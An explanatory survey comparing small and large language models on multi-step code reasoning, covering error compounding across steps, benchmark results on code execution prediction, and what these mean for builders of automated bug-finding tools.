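# Small and large language models on multi-step code reasoning, and what the gap means for automated tools

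## What is being compared: model size, open weights and multi-step code reasoning

A language model is a program that predicts how a piece of text continues. Software companies now build such models into tools that search source code for bugs, sort the warnings that older checkers raise, or write repairs. The builder of such a tool usually chooses between a small model that runs on the builder's own machine and a large one that a company such as OpenAI, Anthropic or Google rents out by the request. A small model costs less, keeps the source code in-house, and is often good enough for narrow, repetitive jobs. It is less clear whether a small model is good enough when reaching a conclusion about a program takes many steps, each depending on the result of the one before.

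### Models, harnesses and benchmarks

A model processes text in chunks called tokens, often a short word or a fragment of a longer one. Given a sequence of tokens, it computes a probability for every possible next token. The surrounding software picks one, adds it to the end of the sequence and runs the model again. The probabilities depend on the model's parameters (also called weights), the numbers that training adjusts until the predictions fit a very large body of text. "Small" and "large" usually refer to the number of parameters.

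Many recent models write out intermediate steps as text, called reasoning tokens, before the answer, and each step can build on earlier ones. According to OpenAI's documentation page *Reasoning models*, customers who use a model through the company's paid interface (its API) cannot see these tokens. The tokens still take up room in the context window, the limited amount of text that a model can process at once, and OpenAI bills them as output. According to a post on the company's developer forum, *How are reasoning tokens, cached tokens, input tokens, and output tokens counted*, 3,000 reasoning tokens and a 300-token answer cost about as much as 3,300 tokens of visible text. An automated tool's request for a one-word verdict on a function may therefore be billed as several pages of text.

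Quantization shrinks a model by storing each parameter in fewer bits. A model with 35 billion parameters takes up 70 gigabytes at 16 bits per parameter and about 18 gigabytes at four. The rounding changes the model slightly, so a score for the full-precision version may not apply to the compressed one. In *Beyond Benchmarks*, an engineer's account of four months spent getting open models to do coding work, Jain (2026) ran four-bit models of about 30 billion parameters on a laptop with 32 gigabytes of memory, but the laptop relied heavily on its disk as overflow memory. A long coding session also needs memory for its history, in addition to the model's weights.

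On its own, a model only produces text. The rest of the tool is the harness: the instructions, the tools the model can call, the handling of memory, and the loop that carries out each requested action and returns the result. An agent is a model in a harness that repeatedly chooses its next action and receives the result. For example, it might open a file, edit it, run the tests and edit again. A bad harness can ruin a good model's work. In one of Jain's sessions, the software between the model and the coding program received a request in fragments and replaced each fragment with the next instead of joining them. Such a fault can make an agent fail before its code is evaluated.

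A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a fixed scoring rule. Its scores depend on both the model and the harness used to run it, and published comparisons often mix harnesses. *Kimi K3* (2026), Moonshot AI's announcement of a very large model, reports K3's score on the coding benchmark DeepSWE using Moonshot's own harness, next to rivals' scores taken mostly from the public leaderboard. The leaderboard lists K3 at 67.3 with a different harness. Some of the gap between two models in such a table may therefore come from the harnesses. A benchmark can also fail to show a real difference between models if nearly every model solves nearly every task (a ceiling effect) or almost none solves any (a floor effect).

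### Small, open and cheap

Models that have few parameters, that anyone can download, or that have a low price overlap less than one might expect, though builders tend to discuss them as if they were the same.

A model's size can be given as total or active parameters. Many current models are mixtures of experts, in which most parameters sit in separate blocks, called experts, and a routing step sends each token through only a few of them. The active parameters are those used to process a given token. Kimi K3 has 2.8 trillion parameters in total, but Yicai's *Moonshot AI Says Kimi K3 Is World's First Open-Source 3T-Class Model* puts its active parameters at 104 billion, because each token passes through 16 of 896 experts. Near the other end of the size range, Alibaba Cloud offers Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, with 35 billion total parameters and 3 billion active. Singh and Vempati point out in *HEPToolBench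 1.2* (2026), a test of 42 model set-ups on particle-physics software, that total parameters track the memory a model needs and active parameters track the computation per token. The Qwen model therefore needs a workstation with enough memory for 35 billion parameters, but does roughly as much computation per token as a model a tenth of that size.

There is no agreed upper limit on the size of a "small" model. *Small Language Models for Smart Data Model Classification at the Edge* (2026) sets it at about 4 billion parameters. Belcak and colleagues (2025), whose case for small models in agents is summarised in *Exstill* (2026), set it at roughly 10 billion. Jain applies the word to models with about 30 billion total and 3 billion active parameters, but declines to set a threshold. Tool builders need to know what one workstation can run, and on that basis a small model has up to about 35 billion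 total parameters. This limit is approximate, since Singh and Vempati served gpt-oss 120B, which has more than three times as many, from a desktop computer with 78 gigabytes of ordinary memory.

Larger models tend to score higher. Across the 34 set-ups with a published parameter count, Singh and Vempati found a rank correlation of 0.74 between total size and average score, where 1 would mean that the two orderings agreed perfectly. But two models with 14 billion parameters each, Qwen3 14B and Phi-4 Reasoning Plus, scored 0.815 and 0.336 out of 1. Some of that difference came from output format. On five tasks that required structured output, three of the Phi model's answers contained nothing that the scoring program could parse.

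A model has open weights when anyone can download its parameters and run it. Lambert (2026), in *Open Language Models*, reserves "open source" for releases that also include the training data and code, and Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) found no such data recipe in any of sixteen notable open releases. Neither term implies a size. Mistral Large 3, an open-weight model in Singh and Vempati's study, has 675 billion parameters, 41 billion of them active. Kimi K3 is also open-weight, but its weights would fill 5.6 terabytes at 16 bits per parameter and 1.4 terabytes at four, and Moonshot recommends serving it on 64 or more accelerators, the specialised chips that run such models. Most customers will rent it from a host, as they would a closed model. In Singh and Vempati's study, four of the twelve set-ups that ran on a provider's servers used open-weight models.

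Open-weight models are not always small, so the short lag between the best API-only and open-weight models is not evidence that the model on a developer's laptop is only three months behind. Raschka (2026), in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, compared the leaders on a composite index on 3 December 2026. Anthropic's API-only Claude Fable 5.2 scored 368. The best open-weight model, Kimi K3.1 Pro, a further-trained K3, scored 337, which an API-only model had first reached 93 days earlier. Epoch AI, using a different index, puts the average lag since January 2026 at about four months. Both lags describe the frontier, meaning the most capable models available at a given date. On Terminal-Bench 4.0, which tests agents that work at a command line, Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro Tech Blog* gives K3.1 Pro 65.7 per cent, against 66.4 for Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 and 58.2 for OpenAI's GPT-6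 Astra. These results are good evidence that open-weight models can compete with API-only ones.

Price can be a misleading guide to model size. Companies sell API models in tiers, such as Anthropic's Opus, Sonnet and Haiku, and the cheapest tier is sometimes, but not always, a small model. Alibaba, for example, sells the small model Qwen3.6-35B-A3B through its API as qwen3.6-flash. The hosting company DeepInfra lists the same model at $0.10 per million input tokens and $0.95 per million output tokens (*Qwen3.6-35B-A3B*). Moonshot charges $3 and $15 for Kimi K3, 30 times as much for input and about 16 times as much for output, although both models have open weights.

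For most API-only models, though, nobody outside the company knows the size. Nikolić (2026), in *Inferring the Size of Large Language Models From Popular Text Memorization*, estimated lower bounds from how much text each model had memorised, since larger models memorise more. Nikolić gave each model unfinished sentences from famous works such as *Alice in Wonderland*, measured how often it predicted the next word, and calibrated the measure on 19 open-weight models of known size. Among Anthropic's models, the bounds rise with price: 49 billion parameters for Claude Haiku 4.5, 405 billion for Sonnet 4.6 and 433 billion for Opus 4.6. This pattern does not hold across companies. Google's budget model Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite has a bound of 124 billion, while OpenAI's GPT-5.4, then a flagship, has a bound of 111 billion. Lower bounds cannot show which of the two is larger, but they suggest that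 a cheap product can be far too big for a workstation.

The method's lower bound for qwen3.6-flash, which Nikolić lists as a closed model, is 35 billion parameters. Alibaba publishes the same size, which supports the method, though Nikolić did not use this model as a test. Other bounds are very loose. For one open model with a trillion parameters, the bound was only 11 per cent of the true figure. For OpenAI's mini model, Nikolić's bound is 12 billion, while a rival method by Li, based on factual questions, gives an estimate of 137 billion. Such products can safely be called only "cheaper tier", so a study in which one keeps up with its maker's flagship does not show that a small model can.

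### Reasoning about code in several steps

Multi-step code reasoning means reaching a conclusion about a program through a chain of steps, each depending on the results of earlier ones. A model can reach the same answer using easier abilities. It can write a function to sort customers by name by assembling familiar parts, without working out what any existing program does. It can name a famous bug by recognising the code, if its training text included both the code and the report describing the flaw. Larger models memorise more, so part of their lead on famous bugs may come from memory. A model can also match surface patterns, going straight from features of the text to the verdict that usually accompanies them.

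A few lines of Python show how far apart pattern and reasoning can be.

```python
def store(raw):
    clean = escape(raw)
    return [clean, raw]

def pick(items):
    return items[-1]        # the last item in the list

def search(db, raw):
    name = pick(store(raw))
    db.execute("SELECT * FROM users WHERE name = '" + name + "'")
```

The variable `raw` holds whatever a visitor typed into a web page. The function `escape` neutralises characters in it, such as quotation marks, that have a special meaning in SQL, the language of database queries. Without this step, a visitor can type SQL that the database will run, an attack known as SQL injection.

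On the surface the code looks fine. User input comes in, a call to `escape` follows, and a query comes at the end, which is the usual shape of safe code. Tracing the values gives the opposite verdict:

1. `store` returns a list of two items, the cleaned text first and the uncleaned text second.
2. `pick` returns the last item of whatever list it receives.
3. Inside `search`, therefore, `name` holds the uncleaned text.
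4. `search` pastes `name` into the query, so the visitor's text reaches the database as SQL.

A visitor who types `x' OR '1'='1` makes the condition true for every row, so the database returns the whole table.

The third step needs the results of the first two, and the fourth needs the third. An error at any step invalidates the verdict, and longer chains make an error more likely. The flaw is also interprocedural, meaning that it spans several functions and can't be identified from any one of them alone. `store` keeps an original next to a cleaned copy, which programs often do for good reasons, and `pick` is a harmless utility.

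If `store` returned `[raw, clean]` instead, the code would be safe but fragile, and it would look almost the same. A crude tool that flags every query built by joining strings would be right about the original, so a test containing only the original could not distinguish this tool from one that had traced the values. With both versions in the test, the crude tool gets one right and one wrong. A bug-finding tool therefore needs two scores, sensitivity (the share of flawed code it flags) and specificity (the share of sound code it passes). A tool that flags everything has a sensitivity of 100 per cent and a specificity of zero.

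### Three ways to match

A claim that a small model matches a large one may refer to average score, success on the hardest tasks, or reliability across repeated runs. Evidence that the models match on one of these measures is weak evidence that they match on the others.

*MetroLLM-Bench* (2026) tests models that run a transit kiosk. A model with 4 billion parameters, fine-tuned for this job, scored 91.32 on the core requirements, which a program can check. Two tiers of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 scored 90.63 and 90.00. The small model trailed both on the broader composite score, and the GPT models kept their advantage on adversarial cases, which are designed to make models fail. The paper limits its conclusion to deliberately bounded tasks, and tracing values through unfamiliar code is not really one of them.

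Bug-finding tools can also have the same average score but find different kinds of bugs. Suppose 100 programs each contain a bug, and that 90 of the bugs are visible inside one function while 10 span several. One model finds 88 of the single-function bugs and 2 of the others, while another finds 82 and 8. Both score 90 per cent. If a team already runs a static analyser, a program that inspects code without executing it, and it catches most of the single-function bugs, the second model is much more useful to that team.

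Measuring a model's reliability takes repeated runs, because results vary even when the model, harness and tasks stay the same. Singh and Vempati ran Llama 3.3 70B five times on their 28 tasks, and it passed between 13 and 16 of them. A difference of two or three tasks between two models, each run once, may therefore be due to chance. Averages also understate how unreliable a model is. In Alibaba's own tests on the agent benchmark Claw-Eval, Qwen3.5-27B averaged 64.3 and Google's Gemma4-26B-A4B averaged 58.8, a gap of 5.5 points. On the stricter pass^3 measure, which counts a task only if the model succeeds in all three attempts, they scored 46.2 and 28.0, a gap of 18.2 points. The stricter measure is more relevant to a tool that checks every code change without human supervision.

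### What a tool builder must validate

Builders have to validate each output, whichever model they use. Jain separates four levels of progress that are easy to confuse: the model loads and responds, it produces coherent text, its tool calls run, and the finished code passes checks of its behaviour. Only the last level gives usable work. Builders usually reach it with a checker, a procedure outside the model, such as a test suite, a compiler or a static analyser, that accepts or rejects the model's output. Checkers also make mistakes. Jain's workflow rejected 36 pieces of code from small models only because the models had renamed some parameters. When Jain later lifted that one rule, 19 of the 36 passed the behavioural tests unchanged.

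The builder must also check that the tool adds something to the model inside it, which passing tests alone cannot establish. In one of Jain's pilots, a frontier model could hand coding work to a small one. The result passed, but the log contained no record of a handover, so there was no evidence that the small model had contributed. Success can be wrongly credited to a model or to the harness around it in the same way.

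Singh and Vempati gave the same five physics requests to all 42 set-ups in two forms. In the first, the model wrote the commands for the physics software itself. In the second, it filled in named fields and ordinary software wrote the commands. Passes rose from 21 out of 210 in the first form to 159 in the second, and among models below 50 billion parameters from 2 out of 125 to 81. The models were the same in both forms, so the gain came from the interface. The scoring somewhat favoured the second form because it allowed stray formatting only there. When Singh and Vempati applied the lenient rule to both forms, for the 17 locally run models whose raw answers they had kept, passes still rose from 11 out of 85 to 72.

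## How small errors per step add up

A model's verdict on the `search` example means little unless the model gets all four steps right. Suppose it gets each step right with probability p, independently of the other steps. Its chance of getting n steps right is then p^n. This formula is the usual argument for paying for a larger model.

If a large model gets 99 per cent of steps right and a small one 95 per cent, the large model succeeds over 5 steps 95 per cent of the time and the small one 77 per cent. Over 50 steps, the figures are 61 and 8 per cent. Over 500 steps, the large model succeeds less than once in a hundred attempts and the small one essentially never. The gap is widest at about 40 steps, where it reaches 54 percentage points. Very short chains produce a ceiling effect and very long ones a floor effect, so a tie on either is poor guidance for a tool that has to trace values through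 40 steps.

The formula also gives the longest chain that a model can complete with a chosen probability s. *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (Sinha, Arun and colleagues, 2025) derives this length as ln(s)/ln(p). For an even chance of success, it is about 14 steps at 95 per cent accuracy per step, 69 at 99 per cent and 693 at 99.9 per cent. Cutting the error rate to a fifth makes the chain about five times as long, so a gain of a few points on a short-task benchmark can make a large difference on long tasks.

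Bug-finding tools often return only a yes or a no, which hides some of these accumulated errors. If half the programs in a test contain a flaw, a model that loses track and guesses will be right about half the time. At 50 steps, the large model would then score 80 per cent instead of 61, and the small model 54 instead of 8. The small model would look merely weak, although it got every step right only one time in thirteen.

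### Errors are not independent, and steps are not alike

The formula assumes that errors are independent, that every step is equally hard, and that a single error ruins the task. None of these assumptions is quite true, and some make the formula's estimate too high while others make it too low.

Sinha and colleagues tested the first assumption with a task that needed no planning or outside knowledge. They gave models a dictionary that paired common five-letter words with whole numbers from −99 to 99. On each turn, the model received one word and had to look up its number and add it to a running total. They tested Qwen3 models (4 to 32 billion parameters) and Gemma3 models (4 to 27 billion), all without reasoning tokens. All except the two smallest were nearly perfect on the first turn. But even for the best model, Qwen3 32B, the chance of having made no errors fell below 50% within 15 turns,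 and accuracy on individual turns fell as the runs went on.

To find out why, the researchers changed the record of the model's earlier answers to make a chosen share of them wrong. With a fully correct record, models with more than 200 billion parameters stayed nearly perfect for 100 turns. The more wrong answers the record contained, the less accurate the models were at turn 100, even the largest ones. Sinha and colleagues call this tendency of a model to make more mistakes after reading its own "self-conditioning". The effect disappeared in Qwen3 models that wrote reasoning tokens, even when every earlier answer was wrong. Errors therefore compound faster than p^n predicts in some set-ups, but reasoning can remove at least this cause.

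Agents that call software tools show a similar pattern. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) reports that, in repeated runs of the agent benchmark Toolathlon, when one call departed from the expected sequence, the next was 22.7 percentage points more likely to depart too. This comparison controls for model and task, but most of the paper's evidence is observational, and some of the clustering of departures may reflect hard tasks.

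Other results are much better than the formula predicts. *APIFlow-Bench* (2026) measured how often models completed individual segments of a workflow, then joined the same segments into chains. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 passed 94.9 per cent of individual segments, which implies 35 per cent for chains of 20, but it passed 72.7 per cent of those chains. Part of the difference arises because the chains were not graded on every earlier check. The rest is probably because a model that handles the early parts of a workflow tends to handle the later parts too.

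Suppose a model gets every step right on half of all programs and 90 per cent of steps right on the other half. Its average accuracy is 95 per cent per step. If errors were spread evenly across programs, it would complete about 8 per cent of 50-step chains. Instead it completes about 50 per cent, because it finishes every chain in the first half and fewer than 1 per cent in the second. A tool built on it would be reliable only for the first kind of program.

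Difficulty can also vary within a chain. If 49 steps are easy and one is hard, the final answer depends almost entirely on the hard one. A small model that gets that step right half the time and a large model that gets it right nine times in ten will be about 40 percentage points apart, whether the chain has 5 steps or 50. The hard step in the `search` example is probably noticing which item in the list `pick` returns, and adding more easy functions around it would not widen the gap much.

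*The Horizon Gap* (2026), a survey of agents on long tasks, calls the independent compounding of errors "a useful null model, not an empirically confirmed law", which seems right. The survey adds that, realistically, runs tend either to go fine or to derail completely rather than decline more gently, and that nobody can yet reliably predict which runs will derail.

### When mistakes get repaired

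Tool builders can do most about the third assumption, that one error ruins the task. Suppose something catches and repairs a share c of the errors before later steps build on them. A step then leaves a lasting error with probability (1 − p)(1 − c), and the chain succeeds with probability (1 − (1 − p)(1 − c))^n. If p is 95 per cent and c is 80 per cent, the lasting error rate is 5 per cent times one fifth, or 1 per cent, the same as for a step that succeeds 99 per cent of the time without repair.

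A small model with good checks is therefore as accurate per step as a large model with none. But the same checks would raise the large model's accuracy from 99 per cent to 99.8. The table gives the chance of completing the whole chain in each case.

| Steps | 95% per step | 99%, or 95% with four in five errors repaired | 99% with four in five errors repaired |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 77% | 95% | 99% |
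| 50 | 8% | 61% | 90% |
| 200 | under 0.01% | 13% | 67% |
| 500 | under 0.01% | 0.7% | 37% |

Giving both models the checks narrows the gap between them from 53 points to 30 at 50 steps, but widens it from 13 points to 54 at 200 steps. Repair shifts the gap to chains about five times as long without removing it, so how much a builder gains depends on the actual length of the tool's chains.

Real errors may cause failure several steps after they occur. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* models this with three states: a clean run, a run that contains an error, and a failed run. On each step, an error enters a clean run with probability q, while a run that contains an error recovers with probability r or fails with probability b. The share of errors that end in recovery is then r/(r + b), so for four in five errors to end in recovery, recovery must be four times as likely as failure at each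 step. In this model, long-run survival depends mainly on r, the recovery rate. That rate doesn't seem to be high for agents left to themselves. In 2,518 recorded runs that the paper cites, they often failed to recover from a first mistake and rarely caught their own errors.

Voting can correct errors without a checker that knows the right answer. In *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors*, Meyerson and colleagues (2025) used it on the Towers of Hanoi, a puzzle in which a player moves a stack of disks between pegs one disk at a time. With 20 disks, the shortest solution takes 1,048,575 moves. The researchers requested each move separately, giving the model only the strategy, the current position and the previous move. They kept sampling answers until one was three votes ahead of any other. Using GPT-4.1 mini, one of OpenAI's cheaper models, the system made every move correctly.

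If votes are independent and each is right with probability p, the right answer is the first to lead by k votes with probability 1/(1 + ((1 − p)/p)^k). At 95 per cent accuracy per vote, requiring a lead of two raises accuracy to 99.7 per cent and takes about 2.2 requests per step. But the votes were not fully independent. A few moves were far more error-prone than the rest for no apparent reason, and one took 18 rounds to settle. The system also had to discard answers that were badly formatted or unusually long, because their errors tended to be correlated. In Sinha and colleagues' running-total task, majority voting helped Gemma3 12B only slightly.

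The puzzle suits this method in ways that code often doesn't. Every move has one right answer, two answers are easy to compare, and the puzzle's full state fits in a short prompt. The request also included the strategy, so the model never had to decide what the steps were.

### What happens on longer chains

*When LLMs Stop Following Steps* (Panda, Kadasi and colleagues, 2026) tested 15 open-weight models on arithmetic procedures of 5 to 95 steps. Each step adds, subtracts, multiplies or divides two earlier values, and the prompt spells out every step. Over 55,000 problems, average accuracy fell from 63 per cent at 5 steps to 20 per cent at 95.

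The p^n formula fits these two figures badly. A score of 63 per cent over 5 steps implies about 91 per cent accuracy per step, which would predict a score of about 0.02 per cent at 95 steps. The formula probably fails partly because some errors have little to do with individual steps. At 5 steps, 29 per cent of the wrong answers were outputs with no readable answer. The other probable reason is that the average mixes easy problems with hard ones. Models scored about 35 points higher on addition and subtraction than on multiplication and division, where the numbers can become very large.

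The study's "exact execution" measure is easy to misread as evidence about model size. It is the share of outputs with the expected number of step labels, whether or not the steps are correct. Between the shortest and longest procedures, it fell by 57 points in a 7-billion-parameter DeepSeek model and by 54 in Qwen3 4B, but by only 2.7 in gpt-oss-120b and 7 in Olmo 3, another 7-billion-parameter model. These smaller drops do not mean that gpt-oss-120b or Olmo 3 was stable in a way that would matter to a tool builder. gpt-oss-120b displayed intermediate values in only 15.5 per cent of its outputs, and its accuracy fell by more than 55 points. Olmo 3 answered just 2 per cent of problems correctly overall, so its accuracy had little room to fall.

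The better measure recomputes each step from the values the model wrote down. Panda and colleagues applied it to the ten models that showed their steps in at least half of their outputs. The share of the procedure completed before the first error fell from 89 per cent at 5 steps to 28 per cent at 95. A constant accuracy of about 96 per cent per step would produce both numbers. The match may be partly luck, since the average covers ten quite different models, but these results fit p^n much better than the final answers do. As procedures grew longer, the share of first errors in which the model used the wrong earlier value, swapped two values or skipped a step rose from 22.5 to 36.3 per cent.

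Panda and colleagues don't claim that their results carry over to code. A task closer to code is simulating a Turing machine, a minimal abstract computer with a tape of symbols and a table of rules. Each rule specifies what to write, which way to move and which state comes next. In *An Experiment on the Simulation of Deterministic Turing Machines*, Lima, Slaviero and Haeusler (2026) generated 116 machines that halt after 8 to 128 moves. They asked four large models (DeepSeek V4 Pro, Gemini 2.5 Pro, GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4) to carry out one move at a time, and ended each run at the first mistake.

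The share of runs still free of error fell sharply after 20 moves. For Gemini 2.5 Pro, the best of the four models, it was below 25 per cent from 60 moves onward. The paper describes this as getting a move right only about 25 per cent of the time, but its formula gives the share of runs with no errors so far. A model that gets each move right about 97.7 per cent of the time would complete 60 moves without error in only a quarter of runs.

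Models did better overall when each request included the whole history of the run than when it included only the current tape. This is compatible with self-conditioning because a run ended at its first error, so the history contained only correct moves, which probably served as worked examples. Trimming the history may therefore hurt a model that hasn't yet made a mistake, even if it helps after one. The experiment included no small models, so it can't show how model size affects these results.

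In *How Robustly do LLMs Understand Execution Semantics?*, Spiess, Devanbu and Barr (2026) asked fourteen models to predict what short, real Python functions would return for a given input. They counted the decisions, such as loop and `if` conditions, that each program made while running. Average accuracy was 58.5 per cent with at most one decision, about 48 per cent with 6 to 15, and 33.7 per cent with more than 27. This decline is slow, equivalent to losing at most about 2 per cent of the remaining successes with each extra decision. Many of those decisions are the same loop condition tested again, so they are hardly separate risks. The groups also contain different programs, 462 in the first and only 75 in the last, so path length isn't the only difference between them. Gemini 3 Pro was the exception and did slightly better on longer paths, but it was right about 99 per cent of the time,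 which leaves too few errors to show a clear trend.

*Demystifying Errors in LLM Reasoning Traces* (Abdollahi, Tasnia and colleagues, 2025) tested four reasoning models on 427 programs with 12 inputs each. The models were right 85 to 98 per cent of the time, depending on the type of input. For each wrong prediction on a valid input, the researchers found the first statement where the model's reasoning differed from the real execution. In 746 of 1,424 cases, a little over half, it was a basic statement such as an assignment or a sum, rather than a loop or a branch. Basic statements are also the most common kind in most programs, and the counts don't adjust for that. Still, the result suggests that long chains of reasoning fail more often through an ordinary slip than through one deep misunderstanding.

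In a test on computation errors, a tool that does the arithmetic corrected only 58 per cent of them. Computation errors made up nearly half of the failures on valid inputs, so at that rate the tool would remove about a quarter of those failures.

### Size or training?

Within one family of models, size helps. In Sinha and colleagues' task, the larger Qwen3 and Gemma3 models stayed correct for more turns than the smaller ones, even when both were almost perfect on the first turn. *L0-Reasoning Bench* (2025), which tests models on writing out error-free traces of simple Python functions, also found that larger models stayed correct for longer, as did models with extra training in reasoning. Across families, that training often matters more than size.

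Panda and colleagues' results show how loose the link between size and accuracy can be. The four models with 7 billion parameters scored between 1.5 and 49 per cent, and the best of them, OpenThinker2, beat all three 14-billion models, one 24-billion model and two 30-billion models. The rank correlation between size and accuracy, calculated from the published scores, is 0.62 across all 15 models but only 0.28 among the 12 with 30 billion parameters or fewer. The second figure could easily change with another dozen models, but it gives little reason to choose a 30-billion model over a 7-billion one on size alone.

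The three models above 100 billion parameters scored highest, at 56 to 60 per cent. Their lead over OpenThinker2 looks modest partly because nearly every model failed the hardest multiplication and division problems. On a simpler subset, DeepSeek V3.2 (685 billion parameters) was right 97 per cent of the time and OpenThinker2 80 per cent. The larger model got through more than 99 per cent of the steps before its first error, against 78 per cent for the smaller. Under p^n, a difference of that size makes the smaller model much less likely to complete a long chain correctly.

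Spiess and colleagues' data allow a more direct comparison, because some of their models share a starting point. Distillation, which trains a smaller model on the outputs of a larger one, raised scores by roughly 30 points. After distillation from DeepSeek-R1, a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model for mathematics went from 34.9 to 65.1 per cent, and Llama 3.1 8B went from 36.4 to 64.9. Doubling the size of the ordinary instruction-trained Qwen2.5 from 7 to 14 billion parameters raised its score by only about 6 points, from 40.9 to 47.2.

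Some of that gain probably comes from the reasoning tokens that distilled models write before they answer. Making a model larger is a poor substitute for having it write out the steps. When Sinha and colleagues asked for a direct answer, neither DeepSeek-V3 (670 billion parameters) nor Kimi K2 (one trillion) could reliably look up and add more than six numbers in one turn.

Training aimed at code execution also helps, but accuracy still falls as programs get longer. *StepCodeReasoner* (2026) reports that a model trained on step-by-step traces beat larger related models. In *Teaching LLMs Program Semantics via Symbolic Execution Traces* (2026), a base model detected 80.8 per cent of property violations in programs of up to 25 lines and 30.4 per cent in programs of 101 to 200 lines. After training on traces of bugs, and with reasoning switched on, it detected 91.7 and 57.1 per cent. The trained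 model was better at every length, but it still lost more than a third of its accuracy on the longer programs.

For a builder choosing among models that fit on a workstation, parameter count is a weak guide to accuracy per step, and how the model was trained is a better one. The very large models still seem to have a lead, though none of these studies covers the frontier models of late 2026. A builder still needs to measure accuracy on the tool's own steps, which need not be expensive. Meyerson and colleagues estimated each candidate model's error rate on a random sample of moves before paying for a million. They projected that gpt-oss-20B, a small model, would be cheapest, and used GPT-4.1 mini only because its API was more dependable.

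## Analysing code without running it: results by model size

*CRUXEval* (Gu, Rozière and colleagues, January 2024) is the best-known test of whether a model can follow code without running it. It pairs each of 800 Python functions, 3 to 13 lines long, with an input and the output it produces. In output prediction, the model sees the function and the input and must give the output. In input prediction, it sees the function and the output and must find an input that produces that output. For example, if a function reverses text and converts it to capitals, the output for `ab` is `BA`, and both `ab` and `AB` are correct inputs for `BA`.

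When it wrote out its reasoning, OpenAI's GPT-4 got 75 per cent of the inputs and 81 per cent of the outputs right. Code Llama 34B, an open-weight model from Meta at the top of the small range, got 50 and 46 per cent respectively.

The functions in CRUXEval were easy by design. Code Llama 34B generated them, and a filter removed any that needed complex arithmetic or ran for many steps, according to *StarCoder 2 and The Stack v2* (2024), the report on another family of code models. Newer models soon scored close to 100 per cent. In August 2025, Yan, Chang and colleagues, in *STEPWISE-CODEX-Bench*, measured 98.2 per cent for Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, 98.0 for OpenAI's o4-mini and 97.6 for DeepSeek-R1. The differences between these scores are smaller than the noise from the choice of 800 functions, which the StarCoder 2 report puts at about 1.5 points. But on the hardest part of Yan and colleagues'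 own benchmark, Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 67.3 per cent and DeepSeek-R1 54.6, a gap of almost 13 points that CRUXEval was too easy to show.

### One function at a time

Code from real projects was much harder for the models of that period. For *CodeSense*, Roy, Chen and colleagues (2025) ran 744 open-source projects in Python, C and Java and recorded the values that variables took during execution. They then asked 14 models what a statement in these runs produced, how often a loop repeated, or whether two pointers held the same memory address. Eleven of the models were small and open-weight. The others were Claude 3.5 Sonnet, GPT-4o mini and Gemini 1.5 Flash, all from 2024.

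No model was right more than half the time in Python when given a function's input and asked what its first statement produces. In C, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and GPT-4o mini were right less than 30 per cent of the time. After three statements, Claude, the best of the 14 models, was right 20 per cent of the time in Python and less than 10 per cent in C, and the small models did considerably worse. The models had the most trouble with arithmetic and library calls.

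These scores are a poor guide to current models, and the tests were harsh even for the models of the time. Several prompts asked for only the answer, which left no room to work through the code, and only an exact match counted. Models did better when a rough answer was enough, such as "a whole number above 10" instead of the number itself. With three worked examples in the prompt, a 14-billion-parameter model distilled from DeepSeek-R1 gave the right rough answer 78 per cent of the time, against 17 per cent for random guessing. A tool that only has to check whether an index can be negative could work with rough answers.

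By October 2025, small models could do the CRUXEval tasks well if they reasoned first. *TREAT* (Gao, Li and colleagues, 2025) tested 26 models on both tasks, using problems from the programming sites GeeksforGeeks and HackerRank. GPT-5 scored 97.8 per cent, Qwen3-32B 94.0 and Qwen3-30B-A3B, which has only 3 billion active parameters, 92.3. GPT-4.1 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which answered without reasoning tokens, scored 63.5 and 57.6. Qwen3-30B-A3B therefore beat those two API models by 29 and 35 points, but it made three and a half times as many mistakes as GPT-5.

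Gao and colleagues also altered the programs without changing their behaviour, by renaming variables and adding junk code, false comments, print statements and hints. On output prediction, GPT-5's average score did not change, while Qwen3-32B's fell by 4.0 per cent and the much larger Qwen3-235B's by 12.3 per cent. False comments alone lowered Qwen3-235B's score by 27.6 per cent. The average score of DeepSeek-V3, a 671-billion-parameter model without reasoning tokens, fell by 28.3 per cent. This sensitivity matters to tool builders because real code is full of outdated comments, and larger models were not less sensitive in these tests.

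### Longer runs and chosen paths

A small model's good score on short functions does not carry over to long runs of the same code. *Evaluating Exact Output and Checkpoint-State Prediction in Real Programs* (October 2026) provides the clearest evidence. It covers 371 Python and C++ programs, most of them solutions to hard programming contests. Each program has one input that produces a short run and another that produces a longer one. In one program, a loop repeats 5 times for the short input and 1,002 times for the long one. The models had to predict the final output of both runs without running the code or using other tools. For the long run, they also had to give the values of several variables at a set point inside a loop and just after the loop ended.

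| Model and setting | Output, short run | Output, long run | Variables inside the loop | Variables after the loop |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol, reasoning | 93.0% | 77.0% | 65.5% | 63.5% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro, reasoning | 91.5% | 71.0% | 52.8% | 39.8% |
| GLM-5.3, reasoning | 87.2% | 64.5% | 36.2% | 33.2% |
| Qwen3.8 27B, reasoning | 82.0% | 44.2% | 16.5% | 14.5% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, minimal reasoning | 46.2% | 32.9% | 7.8% | 12.6% |
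| Qwen3.8 27B, no reasoning | 12.2% | 13.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |

With reasoning on, the small Qwen model trails OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol by 11 points on short runs, 33 on long runs and 49 on the variables.

The columns differ in more than input length. A longer input can also send a program down other branches and produce bigger numbers, and the questions about variables use a modified copy of the program and require structured output. Each model answered each question only once. Even so, given the drop between the second and fourth columns, some of the correct final outputs probably came from spotting a pattern rather than tracing the loop. In the program with 1,002 repetitions, the long input is just `01` repeated 501 times. One of the three variables after the loop is the final output itself, and the other two both equal 2, so a model that had traced the loop should find the question about variables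 only slightly harder.

All the models did badly on production code. In 30 of the 400 cases, the program was a single routine from NetworkX, a Python library for working with graphs. GPT-5.6 Sol with reasoning answered 6 of its 120 questions on these cases correctly, and the other six settings answered none correctly. These scores are too close to zero to rank the models, but they show that even hard contest programs are easier to analyse than some library code.

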